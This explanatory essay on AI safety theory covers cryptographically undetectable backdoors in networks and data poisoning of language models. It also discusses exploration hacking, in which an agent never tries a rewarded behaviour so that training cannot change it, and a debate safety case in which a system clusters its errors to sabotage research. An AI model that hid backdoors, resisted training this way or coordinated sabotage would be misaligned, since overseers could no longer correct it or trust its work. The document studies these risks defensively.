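A dishonest trainer can hide a failure in a network as a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer can do this so that no efficient test distinguishes the network from an honestly trained one. Efficient here means polynomial-time, as for the traders in logical induction.

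One construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. The network gives whatever output the trainer wants if the signature is valid, and behaves normally otherwise. A tester who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to see any difference. If only one 256-bit value is valid, a random guess succeeds with probability around 10⁻⁷⁷.

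Someone who can read the weights might notice the extra component. For some simple training methods that use random features, Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction, which stays hidden even from a tester with all the weights and the training data.

This limit applies to all the methods in this section. Random testing has a negligible chance of finding a valid signature. Splitting a rare event into levels doesn't help, and neither does an adversary that learns by trial and error, because a forged signature that is nearly right gives no sign of being close. Proof is limited too. A fast program that certified most honestly trained networks of the kind in the second construction, but never one with a backdoor, would distinguish the two kinds of network, which the theorem rules out.

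The theorem concerns detection, so developers might still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, for example by retraining. They might also use networks with a special structure that makes proofs easier. The backdoor is harmless under random inputs, because no one without the key will trigger it.

The theorem also concerns networks that somebody built to deceive. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret key and arranges the weights so that they look random to everyone else. Ordinary gradient descent uses no such key, and its training objective does not reward failures for being hard to find. A component that checks signatures would need many precisely set weights and would not reduce the loss on normal data. In singular learning theory, it would raise λ without improving the fit, so a Bayesian learner would give such a network very little probability compared with the same network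 without the component. This is a reason to expect accidental failures to be easier to find than planted ones, though nobody has proved it for gradient descent.

KataGo's failures partly support this expectation. Nobody planted the ring weakness, and an adversary found it with a modest share of the computing power used to train KataGo. However, researchers know only about the accidental failures their searches could find. The number of these is weak evidence of how many others training leaves behind, and estimating that would require a theory of training.

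The theorem matters more directly when developers don't control how a network was made. A company that trains a network with its own code and random numbers doesn't face the dishonest trainer the theorem assumes, but one that downloads the weights has to trust whoever produced them. Training data are harder to control, since language models learn from text that anyone can publish, and an outsider can plant examples that teach the network to respond to a secret phrase. Such a backdoor can survive ordinary testing without being undetectable in the cryptographic sense.

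## Can a theory of typical training support a safety claim about an adversarial or superhuman system?

A theory of typical training could support a safety claim by helping developers avoid creating a dangerous system, or by helping them predict what a finished system will do when something searches for its failures. Avoiding a dangerous system is probably easier, because nothing is working against the developers before the system exists.

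### What should researchers assume about future systems?

Nate Soares of MIRI uses the term "sharp left turn" for a point at which AI capabilities advance quickly and the alignment methods that worked on weaker systems stop working. Such worries motivate much of agent foundations. The 2023 post *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* accepts this failure as plausible but relatively unlikely. It argues that the science of deep learning, which looks for general principles about how neural networks learn, is a better response. It counts singular learning theory (SLT) as part of this science.

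The argument is that the more researchers assume about future systems, the more they can prove or measure, but the more likely it is that one of their assumptions is false. Assuming that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023 is risky. Assuming only that they will be agents with some objective leaves researchers little to work with, which, according to the post, is why agent foundations has progressed slowly. Assuming that they will be neural networks falls between these two, and is arguably also safer than assuming ideal agents, since people still disagree about whether advanced AI systems will fit any theory of ideal agents.

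One of the post's examples is a hypothesis that networks learn separate skills in sequence, starting with those that reduce the loss most. If general intelligence had a simple core, training would then find it early, so a sudden jump in ability late in training would be unlikely. This prediction would apply to networks that nobody has built yet, but it depends on how often the core would help with the training data. A simple skill that helped with very few examples could still appear late.

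Even if future systems are neural networks, SLT's theorems apply only when the data source is unchanging and the learner is Bayesian. The post concedes that the science of deep learning can't determine what goals an AI system should have.

One reply questions whether the systems that need to be safe will all be trained by gradient descent. Human values would have to survive the change from people to neural networks as the smartest things alive, and then a second change to whatever those networks design. That successor might be a hand-coded search program or a network with a learning rule copied from the brain, and a theory of gradient descent would cover neither. The commenter thinks that stopping progress to prevent the second change would be as hard as stopping it now.

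AI companies already use their models for a growing share of the research on the next ones, so the reply doesn't only concern the distant future. But the successors so far are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and a theory of training applies to them as well as it did to their predecessors. If an AI system proposes a different kind of successor, the theory might help people judge whether to trust the system that proposed it, but someone would still have to check the design.

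### Steam engines

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, argues for theory by comparing AI today with steam power in the early nineteenth century. Engineers were then improving engines by trial and error and pushing them to higher pressures. In 1817 a boiler explosion in Norwich killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Hoogland compares these measures to more interpretable systems, guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities. Thermodynamics came decades later and explained regularities that engineers had only measured. He hopes that singular learning theory can do something similar for deep learning.

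In this account, engineers had practical rules before they had a theory, so it also shows how far they can get without one. A pressure test is also much more informative than any test of an AI system. Pressure acts on every part of a boiler's wall at once, so a boiler that passes had no part too weak for that pressure and should withstand lower pressures too. Inputs to an AI system have no such scale of difficulty. For example, KataGo was stronger than the best human players but lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

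A misaligned system might look for weak points, behave well during inspections and learn from past failures. An attacker also looks for weak points. Thermodynamics never had to describe an opponent, because steam in a boiler does none of these things.

The comparison with a boiler works better before a hostile system exists. If Pope is right that gradient descent isn't trying to defeat its developers, then predicting the result of training is more like predicting when a boiler will burst. Timaeus mainly wants to make this kind of prediction. In Hoogland's account, training data shape the structures inside a network, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. A deceptive system and an honest one could behave identically in training, so developers would have to tell them apart by their structure, and ideally choose data that don't produce the deceptive one. Researchers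 at Timaeus accept that this progress would not guarantee safety on its own, but they think it may be necessary.

### When a system influences its own training

In its agenda, UK AISI wants a theory of training that could forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, so that developers could intervene before it does harm and before they pay for the rest of the training run. It treats protection against attackers as a separate problem. It considers average-case arguments weak there, and calls robustness guarantees "our only line of defence" for models in open environments. It also asks whether theorists could derive, from assumptions about an adversary's power, a limit on the harm that a system's mistakes could cause.

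Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate the two problems, because an agent's own choices determine which data it learns from. Suppose an agent would earn more reward if it reported its mistakes. If it reports them in 1 per cent of a million training episodes, gradient descent can reinforce the behaviour 10,000 times. If it reports them only once in ten million episodes on average, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never does so in those million episodes, in which case gradient descent has nothing to reinforce. An agent that understood this could preserve its existing behaviour by never trying the alternative, which researchers call exploration hacking.

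The extension of SLT to reinforcement learning correctly predicted how λ would change as the mouse learned to find the cheese, but the mouse wasn't trying to influence its training. UK AISI lists as an open question whether theories of ordinary training can cover training in which the policy and its data change together. It also asks how quickly models lose their safety constraints under continued fine-tuning, and whether anyone can prove a limit on that rate. Without such a limit, a claim about a trained model may no longer be true after the next round of fine-tuning.

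### Predicting which solution training selects

Despite these difficulties, a theory of training might still support more limited claims. It might predict which solution training selects, or rare as well as average behaviour. It might help researchers find structure inside a network that they could then check by proof, or it might supply one premise in a larger safety case.

To use a prediction about the selected solution, developers would need the theory to be right about real training, and they would need a limit on any optimization that comes afterwards. Timaeus has tested the prediction using susceptibilities. The term comes from physics, where it measures how strongly a system responds to a small outside change. Here the system is a Bayesian learner, and the change is in its training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define the susceptibility of a component *C*, such as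 an attention head, to a token *y* in a context *x* as

$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

The covariance is over weights *w* drawn from the posterior, in practice near the trained weights. φ_C measures how much the loss changes when only the weights in *C* vary, ℓ_xy is the loss on this token, and *L* is the average loss. If the changes to *C* that raise the average loss tend to lower the loss on this token, the covariance is negative. The susceptibility is then positive, because giving the token more weight in training would make those changes more probable.

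If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities for many components and tokens, and *dh* is a small change in how much weight each token gets, the expected values μ of the measurements φ_C change by

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu$$

gives the change in the data for a desired change in structure, up to a constant factor. Wang and Murfet call this reverse calculation patterning. The matrix χ† is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. For example, if a component has susceptibilities of 3 and 1 to two kinds of text, the smallest way to raise its measurement by 10 is to add 3 units of one kind and 1 of the other. Some changes in structure are out of reach, because no reweighting of the available data would produce them.

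In 2025, Baker and colleagues studied a small language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, and found a pattern in its susceptibilities that linked repeated phrases in the text to the heads that learn to continue them. Wang and Murfet then trained new networks of the same design, giving the tokens in these phrases zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, with four networks for each setting. With zero weight, the heads almost never formed. With normal weight, a network typically had one such head and sometimes two. With four times the weight, the heads formed earlier and there were often three. Changing the weight also affected the networks' responses to other text, such as numbers and word endings, and raised their loss on the original data.

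Unsurprisingly, a network learns less about repetition when its training ignores repetition. The results of a simpler experiment, in which Wang and Murfet chose the changes by inspection instead of using the formula, are also unsurprising. They removed long runs of spaces from the data, and the structure that had organised these runs in a map of the model's susceptibilities lost its shape. They then added long runs of closing curly brackets, and a similar structure formed for those.

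In a harder test, networks had to classify strings of up to 40 brackets by whether they were properly nested. For example, (()) is properly nested, but ))(( is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet used a design by Li and colleagues that leaves improperly nested strings with equal numbers of each bracket out of the training data. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets, and its answers on the withheld strings show which rule it learned.

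To find data that would favour one rule, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings in 30 trained networks. They looked for strings that would raise λ much more for one rule than for the other, then generated more of the same kinds. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one type than of the other and also meet a condition on bracket order. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

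| Training data | Effect on the estimated λ | Average accuracy on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises for networks that check nesting, hardly changes for those that count | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Falls for both, and most for those that check nesting | 49.7% |

As predicted, the "almost nested" data made the nesting rule more complex in SLT's sense, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" data also moved the networks in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet had expected it to do this by raising λ for counting, but it did not. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes very small ones.

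The effect sizes are harder to reconcile with the theory. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so with 200,000 training strings, a difference of 1 in λ would give posterior odds of 200,000 to one. On the original data, most networks counted but some checked the nesting. This mixture implies that either the two values of λ are within about 0.2 of each other, ignoring lower-order terms, or gradient descent doesn't closely follow the posterior. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between gradient descent and the posterior is still a hypothesis.

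They also knew both solutions in advance and had withheld strings that could distinguish them. A developer in that position could presumably add some of those strings to the training data with the right labels. Patterning would be more useful when developers can't write or label the examples that separate an honest system from a deceptive one, but then it is harder to know which networks to measure.

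Suppose a theory did predict the share δ of training runs that end in a network with the wrong goal. Suppose also that networks from all other runs give harmful answers with probability at most ε. If developers choose among *N* runs, and later optimization makes no answer more than *C* times as likely, the chance that a given answer comes from a network with the wrong goal or is harmful for some other reason is at most

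$$N\delta+C\varepsilon.$$

In the bracket experiment, none of the 100 networks trained on "almost nested" strings checked the nesting, but the true share of networks that would do so could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If δ is 3 per cent, ε is one in a million, *C* is 1,000 and there is only one run, the bound is 3.1 per cent, nearly all of it from δ. Every copy of the network has the same weights, so the developer faces a 3 per cent chance that all of them have the wrong goal, rather than errors in 3 per cent of answers.

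Nobody has yet obtained δ from the theory. Wang and Murfet's networks were small enough that they could train hundreds of them and measure the results. Developers of the largest models would have to predict δ from measurements on one or a few runs. They know *C* for best-of-*N* sampling, but not for an attacker who chooses the prompts.

Calculating susceptibilities also takes a lot of computation, about 500 times as much as training the model in the experiment with repeated phrases. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computation needed for training rises faster with size than the computation needed to measure one stage of it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, an interview with Timaeus's founders, reports measurements of structural change during training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Those measurements track training without steering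 it, and Wang and Murfet steered training only in the 3-million-parameter model and the bracket classifiers.

### Predicting behaviour on rare inputs

Hoogland describes susceptibilities as a first step towards predicting behaviour under distribution shift. If a small fraction *h* of the data comes from a new source, the expected value of a measurement φ becomes approximately

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h\approx\langle\phi\rangle_0+n\beta\,\chi\,h,$$

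where β is the same setting as in the estimate of λ. This is the start of a Taylor series, which approximates a function by adding terms in *h*, *h*² and so on. Physicists often need only one or two terms, and Hoogland suggests that the same might be true here.

The formula describes a learner that has trained on the shifted data, not a finished network that receives new inputs with its old weights. An attacker's shift also isn't small, because someone who types the same prompt every time has replaced the whole distribution.

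Even a small change in the training data can make the approximation fail if it causes a phase transition. In the earlier comparison between a simple solution *U* and an accurate solution *V*, the odds after 100,000 examples were almost four million to one for *U*. Suppose *V*'s loss is one nat lower on one example in a thousand and the same on the rest. If three in every 10,000 training examples are replaced with examples on which *V* does better, and nothing else changes, *V*'s advantage from loss rises from 100 nats to 130, and *V* becomes almost certain. The first-order formula gives *V* a probability of about one in 120,000. Adding more terms would not help, because in this example the series stops converging when the new examples make up more than about 0.015 per cent of the data.

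A theory could correctly predict the average failure rate on every input and still miss what an adversary would find. Suppose training could produce any of a thousand equally likely networks, and each fails on a different one of a thousand inputs. Averaged over the networks, every input has only a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, but an attacker can find the input on which the deployed network always fails. To support a claim about attackers, the theory would have to describe the worst input for the particular network that training produced.

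No existing theory of typical training can support such a claim. Computational mechanics gives exact forecasts for rare histories, but only for a predictor that is exactly optimal. Methods for estimating rare events apply to a particular network, but they rely on a stated distribution of inputs or an assumption about the tail. A theory of training might help by deriving the exponential tail that Jones and colleagues assume, or by predicting which networks violate that assumption. Either result would make their forecasts from small tests much more trustworthy.

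### Finding structure that a proof can check

If developers used the theory only to suggest where to look, errors in the theory would matter less. SLT could supply the explanations for compact proofs, where a wrong explanation weakens the bound but never makes it false. The developers would not need to assume that gradient descent follows the posterior, because the proof would be about the trained weights themselves.

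There is some evidence that susceptibilities find real structure. Hoogland reports that, in a small language model, one pattern in the susceptibilities separated the heads that continue repeated phrases from the other heads, and another separated the heads that store common multi-word phrases. Wang and Murfet also cite work by Gordon and colleagues (2026), who grouped text by its susceptibilities in a model with 14 million parameters. Half of the groups matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a related model with 70 million parameters.

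Turning such findings into proofs would take several more steps. Researchers would need to explain what the heads involved in a task compute, as well as identify them, and to bound the effect of every other weight. Compact proofs become too loose when they bound those other weights. In Wang and Murfet's small model, the pattern linked to repeated phrases accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in susceptibilities. Almost all the rest came from a single pattern, which Hoogland describes as uniform and not particularly interesting.

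Susceptibilities also depend on the text used to measure them. If a group of weights has no effect on the model's behavior on any of that text, even when the measurement disturbs those weights, its susceptibilities are zero and the method can't find it. The method could therefore miss a component that becomes active only on an attacker's input. A complete proof would have to account for such weights, but SLT would not have helped to explain them. No published proof seems to have used an explanation from SLT.

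### One premise in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A theory of training might support one step of such an argument even if it could not prove safety alone. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show where such a theory might fit. They describe their sketch as the first to use theory about training methods, instead of test results, as its central evidence.

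Buhl and colleagues imagine a system slightly better than people at AI research, which a company wants to use without letting it sabotage the results. One copy answers researchers' questions and cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The sketch covers the copy that runs experiments, and they say the other copy would need a similar argument.

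People may be unable to judge the system's work directly, so the developers train it through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. In the version Buhl and colleagues consider, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each a probability. The ideal procedure would examine every possible argument and counterargument, but that would take far too much computation. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answer by following one line of argument, because good debaters anticipate how the other lines would end. A known danger is an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake that neither debater can find with realistic computing power.

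The safety case consists of four claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Proofs that suitable debaters exist, and signs that more training brings little improvement | The system may be avoiding strategies that would earn more reward |
| At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | Proofs about the debate rules and tests of human judgement | Human judges may make systematic mistakes |
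| In use, the error rate stays below ε | Continued training on the system's actual work | Some mistakes happen before retraining corrects them |
| Errors at rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Isolation, resets and an analysis of possible attacks | The system may coordinate its errors |

At a global equilibrium, neither debater can improve its expected reward by changing its policy. At a local equilibrium, small changes don't help, but a very different policy might. Buhl and colleagues say they have only weak evidence that ordinary training would find the global equilibrium in a realistic time. The evidence is a result about much simpler games, in which a computer can find the equilibrium efficiently.

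They compare debate to Go, where a game between strong players follows only one path through the possible moves but is still evidence about which moves were best. KataGo shows how this can go wrong, because its ring weakness did not show up in its games against itself. One check they propose is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed, and see whether the fixed debater's reward falls sharply. Researchers found KataGo's weakness in essentially this way.

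Buhl and colleagues also propose a check that uses SLT. Susceptibilities might reveal whether some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward, which would suggest that the system had been avoiding a high-reward strategy. Nobody has demonstrated this, and because susceptibilities are estimated from weights near the current ones, they might miss a better strategy that requires very different weights. UK AISI poses the broader problem of whether learning theory can be used to detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable evidence about exploration a major gap, and expect any solution to require new methods for looking inside the network.

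Even if training does converge, the guarantee covers only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. The sketch borrows Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings and adds a term for the errors that debate leaves. Over *T* decisions, the total loss is at most on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T,$$

where ρ is the most that one decision can lose and *k* is the delay before retraining. If ρ and *k* are 1 and ε′ is one in a thousand, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. From then on the leftover errors dominate, and the bound on the average loss per decision never falls below 0.001, however long training continues.

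Buhl and colleagues treat the system as though it would use each of these errors as harmfully as possible, and argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than its error rate allows. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is one in a thousand, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten in one run is about one in ten million. But a system could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take ten bad actions in the other. It would have the same error rate but succeed at sabotage in a tenth of its runs.

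Buhl and colleagues propose to support this step by calculating the expected number of bad actions, but that number is one per run in both cases. The safety case therefore also needs evidence about how errors cluster. A theory of training might help provide that evidence by predicting whether mistakes come from scattered gaps in learning or from a single structure inside the network.

They also suggest combining this argument with others, so that the case could survive a flaw in one of them. If three arguments each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their flaws were independent, all three would be wrong only once in a thousand cases. But if all three assumed that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, one mistake could undermine them all. The seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's password example have the same problem.

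*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases because they mostly try to justify a system after its developers have built it. Safety-critical industries also use safety cases during development, to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A theory of training could be most useful during development. The Cognitive Revolution gives the example of Claude 4, a family of AI models. Anthropic accidentally left out a safety dataset during training, and the model became willing to follow harmful instructions from the people configuring it. Anthropic found the problem by testing the model's behaviour and fixed it. Measurements during training might have caught it earlier, although nobody has shown this for that model.

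Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". Their third and fourth claims fail in a high-stakes setting. They hope that methods for detecting exploration hacking could also find situations where a system would behave badly, so that developers could train on them in advance. They say that the low-stakes assumption will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but that their sketch might cover an earlier system that helps with alignment research for them.
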